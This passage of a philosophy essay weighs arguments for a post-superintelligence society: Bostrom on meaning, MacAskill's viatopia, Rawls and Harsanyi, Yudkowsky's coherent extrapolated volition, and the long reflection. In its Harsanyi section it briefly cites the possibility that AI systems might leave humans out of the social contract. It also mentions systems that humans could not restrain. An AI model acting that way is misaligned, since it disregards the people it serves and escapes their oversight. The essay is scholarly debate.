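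In a 2024 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *The path to utopia*, Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. People have always had to earn money and look after themselves, and he wonders whether they would become "contented pleasure blobs" if they no longer had to do anything. Agatonović (2025) likewise observes that work has traditionally been a way for people to realise themselves.

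According to The Independent, Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility. One is pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily. Another is richer experience, such as a deeper appreciation of nature or quantum physics. People could also do things worth doing for their own sake. They could give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to move a ball only by hitting it with a club, because carrying it to the hole would not be golf. Finally, people could remain entangled in one another's lives, for example by making a gift by hand for someone they love.

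Artificial purposes would preserve effort and skill, but it is less clear that they would preserve the experience of being needed. Suppose the clerk's proudest memory is of staying late in December to correct an error that would have left forty people without pay over Christmas. In a post-instrumental society, an AI system could design an equally absorbing problem for her. But if she learned that someone had planted the error for her to fix, she would probably think less of what she had done, even if it felt the same at the time.

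The handmade gift is a better reply. If the clerk's daughter wants a scarf that her mother knitted, no machine can supply one, however well it knits. The clerk would still be needed wherever somebody wanted something from her in particular. But this would not help a person nobody loved, who today can still be useful to strangers as a nurse or a bus driver.

Some philosophers think a life is meaningful only if the person makes a real difference. Hammerton reports that, on Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. If machines could produce everything of value, lives in a deep utopia would not meet this condition. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to love and appreciate the good. He also suggests that beauty and pleasure might compensate for some loss of meaning. Hammerton replies that Bostrom never explains how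 to weigh one against the other, so he has not shown that the trade would be worthwhile. The extrapolation argument has the same problem, because people have to compare what they would gain with what they would lose to know that life would be better overall, and they cannot learn how to do that by remembering a moment of bliss.

### Whether more is better

Even a good that survives in the new society may not keep improving life as people get more of it. Bostrom says in the interview that removing a large wart would probably improve somebody's face, but that the face would eventually look worse if the surgeon kept making supposed improvements. He thinks imagined utopias go wrong in the same way, as Karnofsky found when he read *Walden Two*.

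People's best moments may be good partly because they are rare. A wedding would be less special to the couple if they had one every afternoon. Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" concedes that people are relieved when ordinary life returns, because they "are not built for lasting bliss", and proposes rebuilding them so that they are. That might work, but the argument originally asked people to judge utopia by extrapolating from their own experience. Now they have to imagine being someone who responds to experience differently, and their memories of happy moments are much weaker evidence about that person's life.

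Extrapolation has also misled people about abundance. As Bostrom recounts, John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people would become four to eight times richer within a hundred years and would hardly need to work. Bostrom estimates that people now work perhaps 25% less, and says they have spent most of the gains on consumption. Keynes wrongly assumed that people would stop wanting more once they had what they lacked. Some of what they buy is valuable only because they have more of it than other people. Growth cannot satisfy two billionaires who each want the longest yacht in the world.

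### A narrow target

In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in *Better Futures*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a society could give people nearly everything they want and still miss most of what matters. They measure how good a future is by comparing it with a gamble between extinction, valued at 0, and one of the best futures that humanity could realistically achieve, valued at 1. A future has value *p* if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best outcome and 1 − *p* of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5.

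Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to do almost anything that does not harm others. War is over and nature has recovered. They then list mistakes that the inhabitants might never notice. The inhabitants might own digital beings who ought to be free. They might create minds that feel constant bliss when what matters is knowledge and friendship, or neglect bliss when it is the only thing that matters. They might also settle too few or too many planets.

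To show how one mistake could be so costly, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of a future as a product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. They give six scores that average 0.78:

0.94 × 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.89 × 0.99 × 0.87 ≈ 0.021.

The single score of 0.03 removes nearly all the value. Small shortfalls also compound, so a society that scored 0.9 on each of seven factors would have a value of 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 and would not count as mostly great.

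How much value the society loses depends on whether the factors should be multiplied. Averaging the six scores instead would leave it with 78% of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the society to a person whose life is going well except that she has severe depression, and in that case one problem does spoil much of the rest. But multiplication also implies that a society with health, love and freedom would be worth nothing if it scored zero for diversity, which is hard to believe.

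Moorhouse and MacAskill have another argument that does not require multiplication. On some moral views, value grows in proportion to the resources used well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible. Other views put a ceiling on how much good a civilisation can add. If such a view counts good and bad things separately, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars could fall short of being mostly great because it devoted one part in 10²² of its resources to bad ends. The only kind of view they find easy to satisfy subtracts the bad from the good and then applies a low ceiling to the result. They think this view is implausible, because a tiny change in the balance could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

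These results are a bigger problem for someone who claims to have designed the best possible society than for someone who claims only that a society would be good to live in. A commenter in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argues that a future with a tiny fraction of the greatest possible value need not be barren, since our own world without any of its harm and pain might be such a future. The clerk could reasonably accept a wonderful life in one solar system without caring about the other galaxies, but it would be harder for her to dismiss the possibility that her comfort depended on owning beings who ought to be free.

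Moorhouse and MacAskill's most damaging point for the extrapolation argument is that agreement on goods such as health, wealth and autonomy will probably break down once everyone has plenty of them. People with very different values all want these goods, partly because they help with almost any aim, but people with plenty of them will have to decide what to use them for. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people walking from the same spot in directions five degrees apart. The walkers are less than a metre apart after 10 metres, but almost nine miles apart after 100 miles. Two readers of Bostrom's letter may likewise agree that love and understanding are good, yet each extrapolate to a society the other would not accept.

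### People with other starting values

The clerk can use Cohen's method without sharing his socialism. In a passage quoted on Crooked Timber, he says his thesis is true of a given person's beliefs as well as of the truth about principles, so she can begin with whatever she already believes. The clerk's brother might support equal votes only because elections let people settle disputes without violence. In the copying case, he would ask which rule humans and digital persons would both obey. He and the clerk might still agree to ban copying just before elections, since she thinks it is unfair and he thinks it would cause a riot.

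The method cannot make them agree, though, and it does not show that either of them is right. Johannsen uses an example from the philosopher Robert Jubb, in which someone believes that all evil people should be killed and that everyone under six feet tall is evil. These beliefs explain why he thinks short people should be killed, but they do not justify that view. If the clerk's brother believed, as an ultimate principle, that only humans count, Cohen's argument would make that belief easier to see but give him no reason to change it.

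The extrapolation argument also lets people start with their own values, but some of them will not reach Bostrom's conclusion. A religious reader may remember a moment of prayer, one of his examples. If she valued it because God was listening, improving her brain would not give her more of what she valued. A retired midwife whose best moments came from being needed might have a reason to oppose a society where machines deliver every baby.

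The least controversial part of the argument concerns the harms that superintelligence might remove. Bostrom says in the interview that removing what is bad in life might be reason enough to want a utopia, even without new pleasures. The clerk does not need a theory of well-being to want a cure for her father's dementia. But she could want the cure and still refuse to let the system that found it set her taxes.

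## Arguments from what people would agree to under ideal conditions

People with different values may still be able to agree on a fair way of choosing. Philosophers in the social contract tradition ask what arrangement people would accept under ideal conditions, such as not knowing how they would gain or lose. This consent is hypothetical, because nobody needs to have given it. The method seems to suit a society without precedent, since people can imagine choosing a society that nobody has lived in, although the imagined choosers still need to know how that society would work.

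### Rawls's original position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined the members of a society, or their representatives, agreeing on the principles that will govern its main institutions. Their agreement must be unanimous and final. In this "original position", the parties choose behind a "veil of ignorance", which means that none of them knows her own class, wealth, race, sex, talents, religion or idea of a good life (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). A payroll clerk therefore could not press for laws that protect clerks, and the owner of an AI company could not hold out for low taxes on AI companies.

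Rawls thought the parties would choose two principles. The first guarantees everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off people as much as possible.

The parties do not know their own place in society, but they do know general facts about how societies work, including the uncontroversial findings of economics, psychology, political science and biology. They need this knowledge because Rawls asks them to reject principles that people could not live by. Hardly anyone could keep a duty to care about billions of strangers as much as their own children, so the parties would reject it.

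Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, people choose principles for their society knowing general facts about economics and politics but not their own place in that society. People lack such general facts about a post-superintelligence order. Economists have studied economies in which most adults work for a living, and no political scientist has observed whether voters can hold a superintelligent administration to a constitution. People can disregard what they know about themselves, but they cannot use imagination to supply findings that nobody has made.

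Superintelligence might also change two conditions that Rawls built into the choice. He assumed moderate scarcity, with enough to meet everyone's basic needs but not to satisfy every desire, and he assumed that people have roughly similar abilities and that anyone is vulnerable to the united force of the others. A society with superintelligence might have far less scarcity and contain systems that all its human members together could not restrain. These changes seem to weaken the case for Rawls's second principle more than the case for his first. A very rich society can still persecute people for their religion, so the parties would still want freedom of conscience, but they might care much less about how the society distributes income.

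In Rawls's theory, the parties choose principles of justice first and design a constitution later, when they know more about their particular society. A detailed proposal for a post-superintelligence order belongs to the later stage, where missing facts about that society matter more.

### Harsanyi's version

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s and reached a different conclusion. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a person choosing between two social systems as if she had the same chance of taking anyone's place. In a society of *n* people, she has a probability of 1/*n* of being the best-off person, 1/*n* of being the second best-off, and so on. She would take on each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If *uᵢ* is the utility, or well-being, of person *i*, her expected utility is

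(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *uₙ*)/*n*.

This is also the average utility of the society, so a rational chooser would pick whichever system had the higher average.

Rawls thought the parties should instead use the maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst outcome. Harsanyi considered this irrational. Suppose someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that she has to fly there to accept. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is dying in a plane crash, so the maximin rule requires her to stay in New York, however safe the flight and however good the job.

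Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a bad rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it reasonable when three conditions hold: the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, she can live with the minimum the rule secures and cares relatively little about getting more, and the other options could leave her in a position she could not accept. He later put most weight on the last two. The parties also have reason to be more careful than someone choosing a job, because their choice is unrepeatable and will affect everything else in their lives.

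### Two societies and an unknown chance of failure

An invented example shows how much depends on the missing facts. In society A, which resembles the clerk's own, equal numbers of people have lives worth 40, 50 and 60 points. In society B, which is run by superintelligent systems, 95% of people have lives worth 100 points and 5% have lives worth 10. Suppose B also has a probability *q* of failing altogether, in which case everyone's life is worth 0.

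| | Society A | Society B if it works | Society B with a chance *q* of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50 | 95.5 | 95.5(1 − *q*) |
| Worst outcome | 40 | 10 | 0 |

If B is certain to work, Harsanyi's chooser prefers it because its average is higher (95.5 to 50), while a chooser who uses the maximin rule prefers A because its worst outcome is better (40 to 10). If B fails with probability *q*, its average is higher than A's only if 95.5(1 − *q*) is more than 50, so *q* must be less than about 0.48.

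Lara Buchak defends a rule between these two, which gives extra weight to worse positions without considering only the worst. For example, a cautious chooser might start from the worst outcome and multiply each further gain by the square of her chance of getting it. A is then worth about 45.6 and B about 91.2(1 − *q*)², so she prefers B only if *q* is less than about 0.29. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Paul Weithman objects that Buchak, like Harsanyi, has the parties reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone, which he finds untenable.

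The equal-chance assumption is easier to defend than any value of *q*. Harsanyi defends it by appeal to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another, and to the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. But the principle that everyone matters equally implies nothing about whether an untried society will fail.

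The principle of indifference gives contradictory values for *q*, depending on how the clerk divides up the possibilities. If she lists two, that B works and that B fails, each has a probability of 1/2, and she should choose A. If she lists three, that B works with elections, that B works without them, and that B fails, the probability of failure is only 1/3, and she should choose B.

Harsanyi would reply that she cannot avoid using a probability. If she can choose between receiving $100 if a candidate wins and $100 if he loses, her choice shows which result she treats as at least as likely. In the same way, a chooser who maximises the average and picks B is treating *q* as no higher than 0.48. This may be true, but it gives her no reason to believe that *q* is that low. Two equally impartial people might put *q* at 0.3 and 0.6, and so choose different societies. The veil can stop them from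 disagreeing out of self-interest, but they may still disagree about the forecast.

The maximin rule avoids the need for a forecast, but it ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is. Suppose the worst-off people in A are starving, at 5 points, and the chance that B fails is one in a million. The rule still selects A if it is applied to every possible outcome, because 5 is more than 0. Rawls need not accept this, since his conditions for using the rule do not hold when the guaranteed minimum is unbearable. They are more plausible if a life at 40 points is decent and a life at 10 is not. So his reasoning supports caution much more strongly in a country where the poorest people live tolerably well than in one where they don't.

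B's designers could also make approval of B depend less on *q*. Suppose they raise its lowest position from 10 to 45 and ensure that failure leaves everyone at 40 instead of 0. B's worst outcome is then as good as A's, and its average is higher as long as *q* is below about 0.83. The clerk would still have to believe these protections would work.

### Who is behind the veil

Harsanyi's chooser has to compare how well different people's lives are going. Harsanyi thought this was possible in principle because the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. Digital minds might not follow those laws, so the chooser might be unable to tell whether a digital mind was better off than a human.

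*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) raises the possibility that average utility might favour a society without any humans if digital minds could be much happier than humans. It also raises the opposite danger that AI systems might leave humans out of the social contract, and notes that humans who imagine themselves behind the veil of ignorance rarely consider that they could turn out to be cows.

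Harsanyi's formula starts with a given set of *n* people, so it does not settle whether a society should replace its members. If the parties include the humans whom the digital minds would replace, each party risks losing everything. If the parties could only turn out to be members of the new society, the replaced humans' loss does not count. A defender therefore has to decide who counts before asking what the parties would agree to.

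### What people choose in experiments

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, suggested using the veil of ignorance to choose principles for AI. He proposed that people behind it might choose different principles for different kinds of AI, and that concern for the worst-off might lead them to require advanced AI to benefit the world's poorest people most.

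Weidinger, McKee, Gabriel and colleagues (2023) then tested the veil on real people in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and kept 2,101 after exclusions. Each participant harvested trees alongside three other players, who were really computer programs. Some players had dense fields and others had sparse ones, and participants expected a bonus that grew with the harvest. Participants chose which principle an AI assistant would follow, either collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping players with dense fields, or helping the players who were worst off. Some participants chose before they knew which field they had, and the others chose afterwards.

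The table gives odds ratios, which compare the two groups' odds of choosing to help the worst-off. If half of the people who knew their position chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did.

| Study | People recruited | What was distinctive | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the harvest | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 |
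| 3 | 891 | Game played in real time | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles called only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

The first result is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6), so the two large studies are a better guide to the size of the effect. The fifth study suggests that people may have responded to the phrase "most disadvantaged" as well as to their ignorance of their own position.

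Weidinger and colleagues also asked participants to choose again after assigning them a new field at random. Some people who had chosen to help the worst-off, and had benefited from it, now had a dense field and would lose by repeating their choice. In the second study, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil repeated it anyway, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. But many of those who had known their position may have chosen the principle because they had a sparse field, which would help explain why they abandoned it. Among people who had first chosen to maximise the harvest and now had a reason to switch, 29% of those who had been behind the veil repeated their choice, as did 33% of the others.

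When participants explained their choices, those behind the veil mentioned fairness more often in four of the five studies. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. People gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for another reason. The participants also seem to have thought about fairness directly, whereas in Rawls's argument the parties pursue their interests and the veil makes the result fair.

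The experiments show that hiding people's positions can make them more willing to help the worst-off, at least when they choose between two clearly described principles with little at stake (the maximum harvesting bonus in the first study was £1.50). With more options, participants might have preferred a mixture, since earlier experiments by Frohlich and colleagues found support for maximising the total above a guaranteed minimum. The researchers told PsyPost that they want to know whether the results hold for other uses of AI and in other regions and cultures.

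The experiments have a more basic limitation as evidence about choosing a whole society. Participants did not know their own field, but they saw in bar charts or videos what the assistant would do under each principle, so they never had to estimate *q*. A closer test would ask people to choose between a familiar society and an unfamiliar one with an unknown chance of failure. If people behind the veil still disagreed, researchers could ask whether they disagreed about fairness or about the forecast.

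Some later work has applied Rawls to AI without experiments. The 2024 paper *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* examines what his two principles imply for AI. It describes a dispute over whether the principles apply to private corporations or only to institutions that can legally coerce people. The answer would matter to the clerk if a company ran the system that decided benefit claims.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

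Rawls takes knowledge away from the people who choose, whereas Yudkowsky (2004) proposes adding it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he suggests that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if we had developed further together. It would act only where the resulting wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help would not just hand Fred box A, because he wants the diamond and would choose box B if he knew where it was. Fred may also want to kill a man he hates, but wish he were not the kind of person who acts on hatred. Yudkowsky would then give that considered wish more weight than the desire to kill.

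Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, limits it to what most existing people would want in common after this process. For example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips. Yudkowsky intended the procedure to find out what people would want in its place, not to serve as a permanent form of government. They might want a constitution, a legislature or no superintelligence at all.

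One objection is that better-informed people might disagree even more. After a thousand years of reflection, the clerk might conclude that people need useful work, and her brother that they need a life of contemplation. Yudkowsky anticipated this and wanted the system to leave options open where people's wishes are unpredictable, and to shut down safely if they are too chaotic to extrapolate. He also suggested that the system should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a particular future. But in the same essay he worried that requiring too much agreement would make the programmers' first decisions hard to replace.

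These precautions make the proposal safer, but it may then fail to select a society. People might agree to rule out slavery and extinction but still disagree about who should govern. The programmers would also have to decide how to extrapolate people's wishes, and Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting points might lead to different results.

Another objection is that people may not recognise the result as theirs. In a second example, Yudkowsky asks what Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and by then he would have rejected many of his people's beliefs. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of the people he might become. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain someone's extrapolated wishes to her present self. She would readily agree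 with wishes at a short distance once they were explained, but would find those at a long distance incomprehensible.

Short distances are much easier to justify to the public. Somebody can open box B and show Fred the diamond, but if the clerk could not understand why her wiser self wanted society B, she would have to take the machine's word for it. Yudkowsky thinks that when one human claims to act for another, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should be enough to stop them, because humans are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering. He thinks a superintelligence calls for different precautions, but the clerk could accept this only if she already had good reason to trust the machine.

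He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge might prevent a disaster, but a judge from 1800 might have rejected the present because of interracial marriage. Even if the judge approved, that would not show that the clerk had reason to accept the outcome.

Even if the procedure worked perfectly, the clerk could not use it to decide whether to let anyone build a superintelligence, because the superintelligence would have to exist before it could extrapolate her wishes. Humans could try to do some of the thinking first, as in the proposed long reflection, but they would lack the additional knowledge that makes Yudkowsky's idea attractive.

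### Whether hypothetical consent binds anyone

Suppose a defender could somehow show that the clerk would accept society B under ideal conditions. Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), denies that this would bind her. He writes that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract.

Dworkin imagines a poker game in which the players discover halfway through a hand that a card is missing. One player wants to abandon the hand, but another refuses because he is about to win. The first can point out that everyone would have agreed to abandon such a hand if they had discussed it in advance. Dworkin thinks this is only a way of saying that it would be fair to abandon the hand. If the winning player can answer the argument about fairness, the hypothetical agreement gives him no further reason to abandon the hand.

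In another case, a man who does not know the value of his painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, the clerk might have chosen society B behind the veil and then found herself among the 5% at 10 points. The fact that B was a good gamble before she knew her position does not by itself justify forcing her to accept the result.

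Rawls also required the parties behind the veil to choose principles that they could honestly support whatever position they turned out to have. They would therefore reject B if the people at 10 points could not willingly accept it.

Defenders of Rawls can grant that hypothetical consent creates no new obligations. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original position helps people discover what their existing convictions imply. If the clerk believes that nobody deserves more political power for being born rich, she can use the veil of ignorance to work out what follows from applying that belief consistently. If the original position correctly represents her convictions, she is committed to the conclusion whether or not she likes it.

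This reply to Dworkin works well for principles but less well for an unprecedented society. The argument for B also depends on *q* being low, which is not one of the clerk's moral convictions. If she thinks *q* is 0.7, she can reject B without being inconsistent or unfair.

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, calls Dworkin's point the "standard indictment" and argues that it does not apply to moral principles. Few people think that their duty not to harm others depends on having consented to it, so a hypothetical argument for such a duty does not fail because nobody actually agreed. Stark thinks that hypothetical consent can be defended in politics too, given a certain view of how legitimacy relates to the obligation to obey. Her distinction suggests that hypothetical consent is most useful for ruling arrangements out. A defender of digital persons can argue that nobody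 would accept slavery if they might be the slave, without needing the slave owners' actual consent. Putting a superintelligence in charge of a country's taxes is harder to justify this way, because people commonly think that taxpayers should have an actual say in who sets their taxes.

Dworkin used hypothetical reasoning in his own theory of justice, as Matthew Clayton points out in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning* (2015), so he did not reject it altogether. He asked how much insurance against disability people would buy if they had equal money and faced equal risks, and used the answer to work out what society owes disabled people. Insurers can estimate the risk of blindness from records, but they have no records for estimating the risks of life in a post-superintelligence society.

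He also allowed that hypothetical consent can matter when someone cannot be asked. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, the fact that the man would have agreed to a transfusion helps to justify giving him one. People who are not yet born are in a somewhat similar position, since others have to decide what kind of society they will inherit. The clerk's case is different because the builders of a new society can ask her.

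## Arguments for keeping options open and for letting people choose their society

Builders can ask the clerk to agree to something less than a finished society. MacAskill would ask her to accept a stage from which people could still reach many good futures, and Nozick would ask her to accept a framework in which she could choose her own community and leave it later. Under either proposal, nobody has to show her that one way of life will turn out to be best.

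### Viatopia

In his January 2026 essay for Forethought, MacAskill defines viatopia as a halfway stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future is. The name means "by way of this place". He compares viatopia to the education of a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but knows that schooling will keep her options open.

MacAskill gives an exact threshold for viatopia in a footnote to the version of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026) that he posted for discussion. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged today by a very intelligent and well-informed observer.

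Suppose that extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible outcome is worth 100. A society with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of extinction has an expected value of 60, so it qualifies. But a society with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of a horror worth −50 also qualifies, because its expected value is 55 (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50). MacAskill has another definition for people who doubt that anyone can measure value this way. The clerk has good reason to insist on that definition, because it requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one.

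She might also want less than MacAskill does. A safe and comfortable society that was certain to stay at 40 would not be a viatopia, but many people would happily live in it. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, describes most people as "satisficers", who are content once they have met their main needs and desires.

To work out what a viatopia would contain, MacAskill borrows from Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" are things that would benefit a society whatever future its members were aiming for:

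- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate and so avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

He adds some conditions that would help a society to steer:

- Many different futures remain possible.
- People are able and willing to reflect on their values.
- Better arguments win out over time in public debate.
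- Decision-making processes help people to achieve what they value.
- These arrangements are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

MacAskill calls the list provisional, but the argument for it is fairly simple:

1. People disagree about the best society, and any answer they gave now would probably be wrong.
2. Some goods and conditions would help them to reach almost any good society.
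3. So people who disagree about the destination can agree to secure these things first.
4. A society that has them can learn more before it commits itself.
5. So people should aim for such a society instead of a final one.

This suits public justification, which lets people accept the same arrangement for different reasons. The clerk might want an end to war so that towns like hers survive, and her brother might want it so that governments stop taxing him to pay for weapons.

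David Mathers, commenting on the essay, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. The comparison with a teenager does not fully answer his question. Parents know that schooling keeps options open because they have watched many children grow up, but nobody has watched a civilisation pass through a viatopia. The clerk can judge some items on the list from history, since a nuclear war would close off many futures, but she cannot tell whether all the items together would give a society half the value of the best feasible outcome.

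### Whether the list is neutral

Amish communities refuse many technologies they could afford because they think those technologies would weaken their families and churches. By their standards, more technological capability is not clearly good. Rawls faced a similar objection about wealth and replied that nobody has to accept more of it than she wants. That reply works for wealth, since a monk can turn down a salary, but not for technological capability, since a virus engineered by others could still infect him.

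The goods can also conflict. The biology that cures diseases can help someone make weapons, and MacAskill's list has no weights to settle how much danger to accept in return for a cure. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, thought the priority should be to delay superintelligence until people can control it, and that any hopeful vision should include that priority. Jonas Hallgren replied that delay might be impossible and that people find it easier to act when they have something to aim for. Viatopia is compatible with either view until somebody decides how much a low risk of catastrophe matters compared with abundance.

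Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, questioned the condition that better arguments should win, because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. The clerk's aunt might treat a passage of scripture as decisive, while a secular philosopher would give it no weight. Anyone who designs a debate so that good arguments win has to side with one of them. Dai thinks solving this would take a breakthrough in understanding how philosophy works, one convincing enough for everyone to accept.

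MacAskill may not be claiming complete neutrality. He associates piecemeal reform with the idea that the state should take no view of the good life, and says only that he wants viatopia to be useful to people with many different moral views. That is a reasonable aim for a coalition, but public justification is stricter, because a single member of the public with a good enough objection can defeat a proposal.

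Stability also conflicts with openness. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill compares his aim to the work of the convention that drafted the US Constitution. He would fix a process of deliberation that allows experiments, and leave the outcome open. But the delegates of 1787 fixed some outcomes too. They barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment to that rule until then. Amendments also need the approval of three-quarters of the states, so 13 of today's 50 can block a change that the other 37 want. This requirement protects free speech from a temporary majority, but also makes the founders' mistakes harder to correct.

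Mathers noticed that the essay doesn't mention the concentration of power or wealth. In the interview, MacAskill treats the distribution of power as one of the main questions about viatopia, and he favours spreading it widely. He thinks any single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views, that the people who reach the top are often terrible, and that they then hear too little disagreement to improve. These are good reasons, but spreading power widely makes viatopia less neutral, because someone who believes one religious authority should govern everybody would have to reject viatopia.

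### Piecemeal reform and markets

A commenter called Simon asked MacAskill when viatopia and piecemeal reform would ever recommend different actions, since piecemeal reformers also want wealth, knowledge and peace. They might differ if a company had an AI system that could end hunger within two years, but only if governments gave the company permanent control of the world's farmland. A reformer who always tackled the most urgent problem would accept, while someone who wanted to keep options open would look for a slower remedy. Popper might have refused too, because he wanted people to be able to correct their mistakes. So the two approaches differ most clearly when reformers consider only the next problem.

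Simon also suggested that markets might be enough if governments prevented any one superintelligence from gaining a monopoly and taxed companies for the harm they do to others. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that economic theory shows only that such markets, under ideal conditions, reach a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, which may not maximise welfare. If one person owns 99 loaves and another owns one, any transfer between them makes somebody worse off, so they may already be at such a point. A government might have to redistribute a great deal of wealth before markets could produce a good outcome. Simon agreed, but thought that existing taxes and benefits might grow along with the economy.

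This proposal has an advantage for the clerk, who has lived with markets and taxes all her life, but she knows them from an economy that needs workers. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill argues that once AI can match people, human labour will soon become worthless and the greatest cognitive abilities will go to whoever can spend the most on computing. Workers can defend their share by striking, but people whom nobody needs to employ would need some other way to make the owners of AI pay taxes. Arel adds that sudden growth would speed up the spread of addictive products and strengthen organisations that seek power. Markets with redistribution could well be part of a viatopia, but people would still need political institutions that could keep the redistribution going.

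### The long reflection

MacAskill and Ord earlier proposed a "long reflection", which MacAskill now treats as one form viatopia could take. People would first reduce the risk of extinction or permanent ruin to a very low level, then spend a long time working out what future is worth having before committing to one. MacAskill once imagined ten billion people debating this for 10,000 years. He now thinks it might not take long, because superintelligence could do so much thinking.

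In a July 2026 discussion of Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord explained that he had instead pictured the reflection happening before superintelligence, since humanity does not have to run the risk of building it. People would develop narrower and safer tools in the meantime. The clerk could support Ord's reflection without accepting superintelligence, whereas MacAskill's shorter version would require her to accept it first.

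The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, a 2021 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only with enormous effort. For example, nobody decided in 1920 to rebuild every city around the car, but undoing the result now would take generations. Hanson argued that preventing all such changes for centuries would require a world government, and that people would get used to a static society and come to see it as ideal. He added that if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

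Ord calls Hanson's objection a straw man. He and MacAskill want to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or settling the galaxy, and he would not give the debate a formal structure. His reply answers much of the objection, because controlling a few technologies is less intrusive than supervising everyday life.

But people would still have to agree on which steps to delay. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion of the post, one participant suggested forbidding only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that irreversibility is a matter of cost, and that perhaps everything except extinction can be reversed at a high enough cost. Another participant doubted that a society could fund research on Alzheimer's disease and still forbid people to live past 120 for the next thousand years.

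Felix Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) that people could not reach the long reflection without making the decisions it is meant to examine. For instance, they might need a global government to eliminate the risk of nuclear war, and they might enhance their minds to think better. EA Forum's *Long reflection* concludes that reducing risk and keeping options open cannot be two separate stages, because people must constantly trade one against the other.

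Stocker also expects some group to gain by breaking the agreement, perhaps by being the first to explore the galaxy. Even if the chance of a breach were only 1% a year, the agreement would have a 90% chance of lasting ten years, a 37% chance of lasting a century, and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. MacAskill's short reflection would therefore be much easier to sustain, but it depends on the technology that Ord wants to delay.

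More time might not be enough. Dai thinks humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, overestimate their own competence, and are easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible arguments. He proposes a long "self-correction" to fix these flaws before anyone builds extremely powerful technology. Ord accepts most of this and sees the self-correction as part of the reflection, but he would make humanity safe first. Dai doubts people can be safe while they have these flaws, because they might end the process early out of overconfidence.

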